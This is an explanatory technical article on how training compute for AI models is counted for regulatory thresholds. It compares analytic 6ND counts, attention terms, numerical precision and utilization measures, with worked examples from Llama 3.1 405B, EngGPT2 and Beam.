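# Numerical precision, sparsity and hardware utilization in counting declared training compute

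## What a training compute figure counts and why it is declared

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers of large models calculate and declare this total, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States use it to decide which models fall under their strictest rules. Several proposed treaties would forbid training runs above a set total. Developers have to choose how to count the operations, and two defensible methods can give totals that differ by a factor of two for the same training run.

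### Training as arithmetic

A language model is a mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of them, arranged in tables called matrices. Software first splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another to produce a probability for every token that could come next.

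Each parameter in a matrix takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so running the model forward over a single token takes about two operations per parameter. The training software then compares the prediction with the actual next token and works back through the same matrices to calculate how each parameter should change. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts this backward pass at roughly twice as many operations as the forward pass. The software adjusts the parameters slightly and repeats the process with the next batch of text, over trillions of tokens in total. Other kinds of arithmetic make up a very small share of the work, so a training compute figure is approximately a count of the operations in matrix multiplications.

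A FLOP is one floating-point operation, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. The two are easy to confuse in print. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the compute a training run uses to the distance a car has travelled. A chip that sustains $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for a full day performs $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. Two such chips perform the same total in half a day.

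### From compute to loss

Loss measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Averaging this over text the model did not train on gives the validation loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a loss of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a formula, now a standard one, that ties loss to the size of the model and the amount of data:

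$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $E$ are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The first term is the penalty for limited model size, which shrinks as $N$ grows, and the second is the penalty for limited data. The last term, $E$, stays fixed as $N$ and $D$ grow. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) describes it as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect model.

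*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the original fit, arrived at these values:

$$L = \frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}} + 1.8172$$

For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, the size penalty is 0.072 and the data penalty is 0.037, which bring the loss to about 1.93. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 0.015, while doubling the tokens lowers it by 0.008. Either change doubles the number of operations, because training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

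That proportionality allows compute to stand in for loss. When $N$ and $D$ are chosen to minimize $L$ for a fixed amount of compute, both penalties fall as $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. With the values above, the exponent is about $-0.18$, so ten times the compute removes roughly a third of the loss above the floor $E$, and twice the compute removes about 12 percent. An error of a factor of two in a declared figure therefore matters, but much less than an error of a factor of ten.

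All of this assumes that the developer splits the compute sensibly between model size and data, and many don't, because small models are cheaper to run after training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example of a language model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which takes $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train. The fitted formula gives it a loss of about 2.27. A model with 34 billion parameters and 640 billion tokens would use the same compute and reach about 2.02. By the same formula, a well-balanced run could match the small model's loss with roughly one eightieth of the compute. That fraction is unreliable because 36 trillion tokens is far outside the range of the runs used to fit the formula, but it is clear enough that the small model has a higher loss than a well-balanced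 model trained with the same compute. No counting rule removes this mismatch between compute and loss, because it comes from how the developer divided the compute between model size and data.

Another weakness of the formula is that it assumes size and data do not interact, as *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, points out. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) adds that the formula often fits the data significantly worse than alternatives do and lacks theoretical support. It is good enough to estimate the effect of a factor of two, but not to give results accurate to three decimal places.

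### Loss is not capability

Regulators care about whether a model can write working malware or help someone make a weapon, rather than about its loss, and training compute is less closely linked to those abilities than to loss. Erben and colleagues cite a collection of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly correlated with lower loss. They call the correlation between compute and performance averaged over many tasks weak, but still strong enough to forecast results on existing benchmarks. Compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

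Part of the trouble is that scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time solves 11 percent of such problems, while one at 95 percent solves 60 percent. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, name such nonlinear scoring as a source of apparently emergent abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives a well-known case, the arithmetic skill of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which stayed near zero in small versions and jumped at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. A jump produced by scoring isn't necessarily harmless, because, as the same article argues, often only the exactly right answer is useful.

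Work done after the main training run further weakens the link between training compute and capability. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues report, extra training on good synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, from 45 to 68 percent, using about 2 percent of the original compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, so a fixed threshold lets stronger models pass beneath it as time goes on.

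Regulators use compute mostly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because it rises with cost, so a threshold spares universities and small firms. *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, concedes that thresholds based on capabilities would be preferable and treats compute as a stopgap until those mature. That seems right. A regulator can use a compute figure to decide which models to look at first.

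### Where declared figures matter

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known threshold. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as consolidated in July 2026, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, though it may argue that the model is less capable than the figure suggests. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to meet these duties.

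A lower European figure, $10^{23}$ FLOP, helps decide whether a model counts as a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's guidelines use it as an indicative criterion for models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. The Commission derived it from eight models, most with one to three billion parameters, whose training compute ranged from $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ to $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

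California's SB 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a higher threshold and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ "integer or floating-point operations", including later fine-tuning. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording and takes effect on January 1, 2027. By the same date, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definition, considering among other things whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

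In these jurisdictions, a false declaration would be an offence by a company that the state can investigate. There is no equivalent safeguard between states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) frames the problem as how the United States and China would each verify the other's compliance with an agreement, and it assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on cheating in secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for agreements or for ways of verifying them. Four of these specify thresholds, with outright prohibitions that start between $10^{24}$ and $10^{27}$ FLOP. The strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would ban training above $10^{24}$ FLOP and monitor it from $10^{22}$. For comparison, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3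 took about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

Two of the proposals also cap the speed of a computing cluster, one at $10^{19}$ FLOP/s and the other at $10^{20}$. The way of counting matters for these caps because a chip's speed depends on the format of the numbers it is multiplying.

### Number formats

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, and a number format is the rule for reading those bits. The formats used in training mostly work like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign. A group of bits called the exponent sets the scale of the number, as the 24 does in $6 \times 10^{24}$, except that the base is two. The remaining bits, the mantissa, hold the digits. More exponent bits widen the range of numbers the format can represent, and more mantissa bits make the steps between neighbouring numbers finer.

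| Format | Bits | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Distinct values from 1 up to, but not including, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | about 8.4 million |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 128 |
| FP8 (common variant) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| NVFP4 (single element) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

BF16 has the same range as FP32 but much less precision. FP8 reduces both range and precision. A four-bit NVFP4 element can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a positive or negative sign.

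Nobody could train a useful model on those eight values alone, so NVFP4 groups numbers into blocks of 16 and stores one extra 8-bit scale per block, by which the chip multiplies every element in the block. (A further scale covers the whole matrix.) If the largest number in a block is 0.012, for example, a scale of 0.002 lets the chip store it as 6. A neighbour of 0.0049 would need to be 2.45, so the chip rounds it to 2 and it comes back as 0.004, while 0.0003 becomes zero. The scale adds half a bit of storage per number and fits the available values to the block's range, but it can't add more values, so a single unusually large number makes all the others in its block less precise.

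Short formats are attractive because they are fast. An 8-bit number takes up half the space of a 16-bit one, so the same wiring and memory deliver twice as many numbers per second. Circuits that multiply short mantissas also need less silicon, so more of them fit on a chip. As a rule of thumb, Erben and colleagues say that each halving of precision doubles the operations per second on the same hardware. They put the peak throughput of Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, at close to $10^{15}$ FLOP/s in 16-bit and about twice that in FP8. A cap of $10^{19}$ FLOP/s therefore allows about 10,000 H100s if it counts their 16-bit speed, but about 5,000 if it counts their 8-bit speed.

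### One model, two training runs

There are three ways to calculate a declared total. An analytic count is based on the model's design and the number of training tokens. A hardware count multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak throughput and their utilization, which is the share of that peak they reached. A precision-weighted count gives an operation less weight if it runs faster or uses numbers with fewer bits.

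The developer of the earlier model, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, might train it twice on H100s, once in 16-bit and once in 8-bit. Utilization in real runs would not match this closely, but if the chips reach 40 percent of their peak both times, the 16-bit run takes about 4.2 million chip-hours and the 8-bit run about 2.1 million. The analytic count is $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for both runs, and so is a hardware count that uses the right peak for each. Weighting by bits, with 16-bit operations at full weight, gives $6 \times 10^{24}$ for the first run and $3 \times 10^{24}$ for the second.

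Suppose an inspector can establish the chip-hours but not the number format. If she takes the 8-bit run for a 16-bit one, she gets $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, half the true number. If she takes the 16-bit run for an 8-bit one, she gets $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, and a model well under the European threshold appears to be over it. Either error is far larger than the 30 percent the Commission allows providers in their own estimates.

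The right figure depends on how good the two models are. If 8-bit training did no harm, both runs would end at the same loss and the equal count would be fair. If it did harm, the 8-bit model would match a smaller 16-bit run. The compute of that smaller run is the 8-bit run's BF16-equivalent compute, and the three counts should be judged against it. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum have both chosen to count every operation the same, whatever its precision.

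The draft treaty shows how easily the number format is overlooked. Its notes estimate that a training run of $10^{22}$ FLOP would take around one week on 16 H100s. That is correct if the chips run continuously at their 16-bit peak, which real training runs do not come near, or at half their 8-bit peak. Training in 16-bit at 40 percent utilization would take 18 days.

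## Counting operations from the model's design

In its simplest form, an analytic count needs only the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the factor of six. Researchers still use the formula, for instance in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025), and so do developers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens with $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Multiplying six by 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens gives $3.79 \times 10^{25}$, which rounds to the reported figure.

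### Where the six comes from

A matrix with $k$ rows and $n$ columns holds $kn$ parameters. It turns a token's list of $k$ numbers into a list of $n$ numbers. To compute each output number, the chip multiplies the $k$ inputs by the $k$ parameters in one column and adds up the products. That takes $k$ multiplications and $k-1$ additions, or roughly $2k$ operations. All $n$ columns together take about $2kn$ operations, or two per parameter. One matrix in Llama 3.1 405B measures 16,384 by 53,248 and holds 872 million parameters, so it requires about 1.74 billion operations per token.

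The backward pass runs from the end of the model to the beginning. When it reaches this matrix, the software has already computed the gradient for the $n$ outputs, meaning how much the loss would change if each output rose slightly. It then computes two more gradients, one for the $k$ inputs, which is passed back to the layer below that produced them, and one for the $kn$ parameters, which is used to update them. Each of these two takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes $4N$ operations per token. Adding the $2N$ from the forward pass gives a total of $6N$.

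Chips carry out a multiplication and an addition together as one instruction, and some people count the pair as one operation instead of two, which halves every total. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, a guide to compute accounting, names this as the most common cause of factor-of-two discrepancies between papers. Chip makers count the pair as two in their data sheets, so an analytic count has to do the same to be comparable with a hardware count.

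### Letting software do the counting

A developer can also have the operations counted automatically. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models, includes a tool for this. PyTorch's *FlopCounterMode* intercepts each operation as the model runs, reads the shapes of the matrices involved and applies a formula for that kind of operation. In the source code, PyTorch's *flop_counter.py*, the formula for multiplying an $m \times k$ matrix by a $k \times n$ matrix is $2mkn$. For a batch of $m$ tokens passing through the matrix above, the tool records three multiplications:

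| Step | Shapes multiplied | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | $(m \times k)(k \times n)$ | $2mkn$ |
| Backward, gradient for the inputs | $(m \times n)(n \times k)$ | $2mkn$ |
| Backward, gradient for the parameters | $(k \times m)(m \times n)$ | $2mkn$ |

The total is $6mkn$, or six operations per parameter per token, for $kn$ parameters and $m$ tokens. Summing over every matrix and batch gives $6ND$ again.

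The tool also catches cases where the rule of thumb fails. *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, the forum post that introduced it, gives the example of a small image model whose first layer takes as many operations backward as forward. Because no layer lies below it, the software skips the gradient for its inputs. The early version of the tool counted a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, until another developer posted a correction. In the same discussion, a PyTorch developer confirms that the counter works on tensor shapes alone, without loading the model, so someone with only the architecture of a very large model could count its operations without the hardware to run it.

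The tool counts an operation as zero if nobody has registered a formula for it, so a developer who writes custom code for speed also has to supply the formulas. It includes recomputation, which the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude. It counts matrix multiplications by the textbook method, even if the chip uses a shortcut that needs fewer operations.

### The attention term

Some of a language model's arithmetic involves no parameters. In its attention layers, the model compares each token with other tokens in the text and draws information from them. Both sides of the comparison come from the text, so the number of operations depends on the context length, which is the number of tokens the model processes at once.

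The number of operations in attention depends on the context length $T$, the number of layers $\ell$ and the model's width $d$, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents a token. In each layer, the model compares a token's list with those of all $T$ tokens to get $T$ scores, which takes about $2Td$ operations. It then uses the scores as weights to average another set of $T$ lists, which takes $2Td$ more. The forward pass therefore uses $4\ell Td$ operations per token on attention. The backward pass takes twice as many, for the same reason as before, so the total is $12\ell Td$ per token.

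That total assumes that every token is compared with every other. During language model training, a mask blocks comparisons with later tokens because the model has to predict them. The first token can use only itself and the last can use all $T$, so the average is about $T/2$. The model therefore needs only half of the scores, and the count falls to $6\ell Td$. Kaplan and colleagues give $2\ell Td$ for the forward pass, which matches the halved figure.

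Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Its attention layers have the same width, since they consist of 128 parallel heads that *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) lists as 128 numbers wide. Meta trained the model mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens. Near the end it lengthened them in six stages to 131,072, over about 800 billion tokens. It kept the long sequences for last because the cost of attention grows with the square of the sequence length. Each way of counting attention adds a different amount to the $2.43 \times 10^{12}$ operations per token that $6N$ gives:

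| How attention counts | Added at 8,192 tokens | Added at 131,072 tokens | Whole run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all ($6ND$) | 0% | 0% | $3.79 \times 10^{25}$ |
| By half, with the mask | 4.2% | 67% | $4.07 \times 10^{25}$ |
| In full | 8.4% | 134% | $4.35 \times 10^{25}$ |
| As in PyTorch's counter | 9.7% | 156% | $4.44 \times 10^{25}$ |

The last column assumes that 14.8 trillion tokens came in sequences of 8,192 and 800 billion in sequences of 131,072. PyTorch's figure is the highest for two reasons. First, its attention formula ignores the mask, according to a note in the source code, and the current documentation for *torch.utils.flop_counter.sdpa_flop_count* still lists only matrix shapes as inputs. Second, its backward formula counts a second calculation of the scores, which makes five multiplications where the mathematics requires four.

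Erben and colleagues also compared the simple formula's $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ with $4.06 \times 10^{25}$ from a more detailed calculation, and put the difference at about 6 percent. They do not state how they treated the mask, but they almost certainly halved the count for masked attention, because their result is very close to the halved count and well below the full one. Halving is the better convention for a declared figure because the blocked comparisons contribute nothing to the model.

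Even the halved count is approximate. Meta reached 131,072 tokens gradually, so the average long sequence was shorter than the table assumes. Meta also stopped tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence. If four documents of equal length share a sequence, the model needs only a quarter of the comparisons that the ordinary mask allows. The count could also be too low, because Meta's description can be read to mean that the 800 billion tokens came on top of the 15.6 trillion. In that case the halved count rises by another 5 percent, to $4.27 \times 10^{25}$. Uncertainty about the number of tokens can therefore change the count as much as the whole attention term does.

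### When the simple formula holds

The European Commission's guidelines allow $6PD$, where $P$ is the total number of parameters, as an approximation for "some dense large language models". A footnote explains that a large model is one whose parameter count is well above one twelfth of the context length in tokens, which is supposed to make the cost of attention negligible.

Kaplan and colleagues also have a one twelfth, but they compare it with a different quantity. In the standard design they describe, a model has $N = 12\ell d^2$ parameters outside its vocabulary tables. Dividing the attention term by the parameter term gives

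$$\frac{6\ell Td}{6 \times 12\ell d^2} = \frac{T}{12d}$$

The number of layers cancels out, and so does one factor of $d$. What remains is a condition on the model's width: attention is a small part of the total when $d$ is much larger than $T/12$. The Commission's footnote has the same fraction with the number of parameters in place of the width, which is almost certainly a slip. (The footnote also refers to a "footnote 16" for support, while the guidelines cite Kaplan and colleagues in footnote 14.)

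As written, the condition excludes nothing, because one twelfth of 131,072 is about 11,000 and even a toy language model has more parameters than that. A condition on width would exclude some models. Suppose a provider trains a model with 20 layers and a width of 2,048, about a billion parameters, on 13 trillion tokens in sequences of 8,192. The model meets the footnote's condition by a factor of more than a million, and $6PD$ gives $7.9 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which is below the Commission's $10^{23}$ criterion for general-purpose models. But attention adds a third, which brings the total to $1.05 \times 10^{23}$ and puts the model above the criterion.

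The error in this example is also slightly larger than the 30 percent margin that the Commission allows. That margin applies whatever method a provider chooses, so relying on the footnote does not excuse a bad estimate, and a provider who reads it in good faith could still get the wrong answer. Requiring the width to be at least 0.28 times the context length would correct the footnote's condition, because the omission then stays under 30 percent of $6PD$ when masked attention is counted by half.

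Frontier models are wide enough that the error makes little difference at ordinary context lengths. It would matter more if developers did most of their training on long sequences, and Erben and colleagues advise using a more detailed formula if those sequences reach around 100,000 tokens.

### Choices the formula leaves open

**Embeddings.** A language model has a table with one list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. At the input, the software looks up a token's row, which takes no multiplication. At the output, the model multiplies its result by a matrix of the same size to get a score for every possible next token. Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary tables out of $N$ because this gave cleaner trends, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted all parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. The Commission's guidelines mix the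 two approaches, since they define $P$ as the total number of parameters but the footnote equates $6PD$ with non-embedding compute.

Whether the count includes the vocabulary tables hardly matters for a large model. The two tables in Llama 3.1 405B hold about 1 percent of its parameters. But in a model with 2 layers and a width of 128, the smallest shape for which Kaplan and colleagues plot results by depth, the vocabulary table has 16 times as many parameters as all the layers together.

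Some models pass the text through the same layers repeatedly. If a model does this four times, each parameter takes part in 24 operations per token, but $6ND$ counts only six. The formula also undercounts operations in image models that slide one small set of parameters across a picture. Erben and colleagues note that the number of operations in these models depends on the size of the image. A tool that counts from matrix shapes handles both cases because it records every multiplication as it happens.

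Developers sometimes train only part of a model and keep the other parameters frozen. Meta taught Llama 3 to process images by training an image encoder and new connecting layers while keeping the language model's parameters fixed. Frozen parameters are still used in the forward pass, and gradients must still pass back through them to reach the layers being trained. Training skips only the calculation of the frozen parameters' own gradients, so Erben and colleagues count four operations per frozen parameter instead of the usual six. If every trained layer comes after the frozen ones, gradients don't need to pass through the frozen part, and the count there falls to two. A developer who counted only the trained parameters would miss most of the operations.

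**Forward passes without training.** Running a model forward takes $2N$ operations per token, even when it isn't being trained. One common method of fine-tuning on human preferences also runs a frozen copy of the model for comparison, which raises the count from six operations per parameter to eight for each token. Erben and colleagues calculate this for Tülu 405B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B. The total for 150 million tokens is about $5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute.

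Generating training data with a model can take far more operations. For the $10^{25}$ threshold, the Commission counts the forward passes that produce synthetic data, including samples the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a model the same size as the one being trained generates the data and the developer keeps one sample in ten, each kept token takes 20 operations per parameter to produce and another six to train on. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving data generation out of the count. For a developer that relies heavily on such data, whether to include it affects the total more than any other choice described here.

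The Frontier Model Forum considers approximations valid if together they change the total by less than 5 percent. Its examples include embeddings, the addition of bias constants, and the rescaling steps between layers. Attention is not on the list, and omitting it can reach the limit by itself. By Erben and colleagues' figures, leaving it out lowers the total for Llama 3.1 405B by more than 6 percent, so Meta's declared compute would narrowly fail the Forum's test and easily pass the Commission's. Had Meta trained only on sequences of 8,192 tokens, the omission would be 4.0 percent with masked attention counted at half and 7.7 percent with it counted in full. The Forum would have to specify which count it means before anyone could apply the rule to a case like this. These differences matter little for Llama 3.1 405B, which is far above $10^{25}$ FLOP and far below $10^{26}$ on any of these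 counts.

### What the count leaves out and what it demands

These formulas don't depend on the chip, the number format or the length of training, so the 8-bit and 16-bit runs compared earlier had the same analytic count. The formulas also exclude wasted work. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B stopped 466 times during one 54-day period, and its count of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations doesn't include any work the chips had to repeat afterwards.

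Leaving out repeated work makes the count a better indicator of capability, because the repetition doesn't improve the model. Number format is harder to account for, because no term in the formula can correct for any harm that 8-bit training does to the model.

The same omissions make the count stable. A new generation of chips may halve the chip-hours for a given model or introduce a four-bit format, but $N$, $D$, $\ell$, $d$ and $T$ stay the same. Anyone can recalculate the compute of a 2020 model and compare it with that of a 2026 model without knowing what hardware either developer used.

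To use the simple formula, the developer must disclose the number of active parameters and the number of tokens for each phase of training. A detailed count also requires the number of layers, their width, the sequence lengths and a record of which parts were frozen. Erben and colleagues propose that developers document how data flows between the phases and, ideally, supply a formula for each one. They acknowledge that developers may regard architecture and dataset size as more of a trade secret than chip utilization, which is one reason they recommend that regulators rely mainly on hardware counts. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, outsiders can read $N$, $\ell$ and $d$ from the files, but not the number of training tokens. An error in the token count changes the $6ND$ figure proportionally.

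## Counting from chip-hours, peak throughput and utilization

A hardware count starts from the machines instead of the model. The European Commission gives this formula for it:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, not the number of parameters as in the previous section. $L$ is the time they ran, in seconds, and $H$ is the peak throughput of one chip, in FLOP/s. $U$ is utilization, the average share of that peak they reached. A developer who mixes chip types uses an average of their peaks, weighted by the number of each. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

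The Italian company Engineering Group used this method to work out where its language model EngGPT2 stands under the AI Act. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, report about 235,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips for pretraining, the main training run. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion operations per second, and the chips averaged 21 percent of it:

$$235{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 3.12 \times 10^{14} \times 0.21 = 5.5 \times 10^{22}$$

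Later phases took another 18,000 hours at lower utilization and brought the total to $5.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, far below the $10^{25}$ threshold.

The analytic count gives a similar answer. EngGPT2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its parameters, and $6ND$ uses the 3 billion active parameters rather than all 16 billion. With 2.5 trillion tokens, the result is $4.5 \times 10^{22}$, about a fifth lower. Some of the difference is due to rounding, because Ciarfaglia and colleagues elsewhere give a share of active parameters that implies 3.2 billion, which raises the count to $4.9 \times 10^{22}$.

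Chip-hours and peak throughput are easy to find. Chip-hours appear in billing records, and peak throughput is on the data sheet, in the line for dense arithmetic in the right number format. Utilization is harder to find, partly because engineers use the word for three different quantities.

### Three meanings of utilization

Google researchers introduced model FLOP utilization (MFU) and hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM. MFU compares the operations that the model mathematically requires with what the chips could do at their peak:

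$$\text{MFU} = \frac{\text{tokens per second} \times \text{operations per token}}{N \cdot H}$$

HFU has the same denominator, but its numerator is the number of operations the chips actually carry out per second, including repeated calculations that MFU counts only once.

Monitoring tools such as Nvidia's nvidia-smi show a third quantity, called "GPU utilization", which is the percentage of time the chip was running any program at all. A chip that spends most of a second waiting for data can still register as busy for the whole second.

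In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) measured how much this busy percentage differs from MFU. They trained small language models on six types of chip, using one chip per run, and varied the number format, the context length and the number of text sequences the chip processed at once.

| Quantity | 1 sequence at a time | 128 sequences at a time |
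|---|---|---|
| MFU | about 1% | 28–44% |
| Busy percentage, Nvidia chips | 40–55% | about 90% |
| Busy percentage, AMD MI210 | 100% | 100% |

The AMD counter only registers whether the chip is active, so it stayed at 100 percent in every run. Putting the busy percentage into the Commission's formula would overcount compute by a factor of two to four when the chip is running efficiently, and by a factor of 40 or more when it isn't. If Engineering Group had used a busy percentage of 90 for EngGPT2's pretraining, it would have declared $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is above the $10^{23}$ criterion for general-purpose models.

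The Commission's wording makes it easy to use a GPU's busy counter in place of MFU. It defines $U$ as "the average percentage of GPU utilisation", which is almost exactly the counter's name in monitoring tools, and it never mentions MFU. The guidelines should specify MFU, which Erben and colleagues name as the measure of training efficiency, although they also list "GPU utilisation logs" among the records that regulators would need.

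### Utilization in large training runs

Erben and colleagues put the usual MFU of language model training between 20 and 60 percent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40 percent and gives 46 percent for PaLM. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 405B. The newest run in the table below is Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active. It is described in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026).

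| Model | Year | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 540B | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | up to 16,384 H100 | 38–43% |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | up to 512 A100 | 21% on average, 31% at best |
| Beam | 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 21% when running steadily, 18% on average |

The two models from 2026 are at or just below the bottom of Erben and colleagues' range. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which have to store and move many parameters for each one they use. A chip can still be fast at a low percentage of its peak. Beam's chips and EngGPT2's both ran at 21 percent, but for a GB300 that is about 470 trillion operations per second, seven times what the A100s achieved.

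Memory traffic is one of several reasons chips fall short of their peak throughput. A chip can only multiply numbers that have arrived from memory. Each training step reads every parameter and writes back an updated value regardless of batch size, so a small batch gives the chip little arithmetic to do per byte moved. Enskat and Wiesner describe their single-sequence runs, which had an MFU of about 1 percent, as limited by memory. Some operations, such as rescaling a list of numbers, involve so little arithmetic that memory speed limits them at any batch size.

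Large runs also require communication between chips. They combine their gradients at every step, and chips that hold parts of the same matrix also exchange results within each layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the overhead of one common scheme at 10 to 15 percent on 64 GPUs, and says that scattering a 512-GPU job at random across a cluster can make it two to three times slower. In Beam's cluster, each chip could exchange 1.8 trillion bytes per second with the others in its rack, counting both directions, but the links between racks carried only 50 billion bytes per second per chip. Communication also competes with arithmetic for the same circuits. Reflection AI found that one rescaling routine was crowding out communication, and replacing it shortened each training step by 10 percent.

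Chips also sit idle while waiting for each other's results. When a developer splits a model's layers among several groups of chips, the last group is idle until the first results reach it. If there are $p$ groups and the developer cuts each batch into $m$ equal pieces, every chip is idle for a fraction $(p-1)/(m+p-1)$ of the time. With 8 groups and 32 pieces, that is 18 percent.

Finally, hardware failures interrupt training. Beam's run restarted 103 times in 20.2 days, or about once every 4.7 hours. The median restart took 9.7 minutes, and the run then needed another 34 minutes to reach 90 percent of its normal speed. Reflection AI estimates that a restart typically loses roughly an hour, which adds up to about a fifth of the run. In 19 cases the run crashed again before it had recovered its speed.

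Erben and colleagues think failures have a minimal effect on compute estimates. They cite an estimate that failures every three hours during the training of Llama 3 lowered utilization by only 1 percent. Reflection AI's Beam run had fewer failures per day but lost far more to them, so the effect evidently depends on how quickly a run recovers. Near the end of the run, Reflection AI relaunched it with improved software, and the share of time spent on useful steps rose from 73 to 92 percent.

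### Matching the percentage to the hours

Failures can make the count too high because developers tend to quote utilization for the hours when everything worked, while chip-hours cover the whole period. Reflection AI publishes enough detail about Beam to show the size of the error.

Pretraining occupied 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, which is 3.2 million chip-hours. At the 16-bit peak of $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s that Reflection AI uses, the chips could have performed $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations in that time. The analytic count for 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens is $3.34 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The hardware count depends on which of the published percentages one uses:

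| Utilization applied to all 21.9 days | Hardware count (FLOP) | Ratio to analytic count |
|---|---|---|
| 21%, steady running | $5.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.64 |
| 18%, average over all steps | $4.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.41 |
| 13.9%, average over all steps times goodput | $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ | 1.08 |

Reflection AI uses "goodput" to mean the share of total time spent on steps that survived into the final model, which was 77 percent. The rest went to restarts, work lost when the run returned to an earlier saved state, and 1.7 days when the cluster was doing something else. Only the last row uses a percentage that matches the hours. Rounding in the published figures explains part of the remaining 8 percent.

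The mistake in the first row is easy to make because the report's introduction gives the figure of 21 percent. The resulting error also exceeds the Commission's margin, which requires a provider to believe that the true figure is within 30 percent of its reported estimate. The true figure would be 39 percent below the estimate in the first row, 29 percent below in the second and 8 percent below in the third.

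The Commission allows this margin because providers may have to estimate compute before training ends, and it expects them to document their assumptions and the uncertainty. Within this margin, a provider who reports $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in good faith may have used $1.04 \times 10^{25}$, which is above the threshold for systemic risk.

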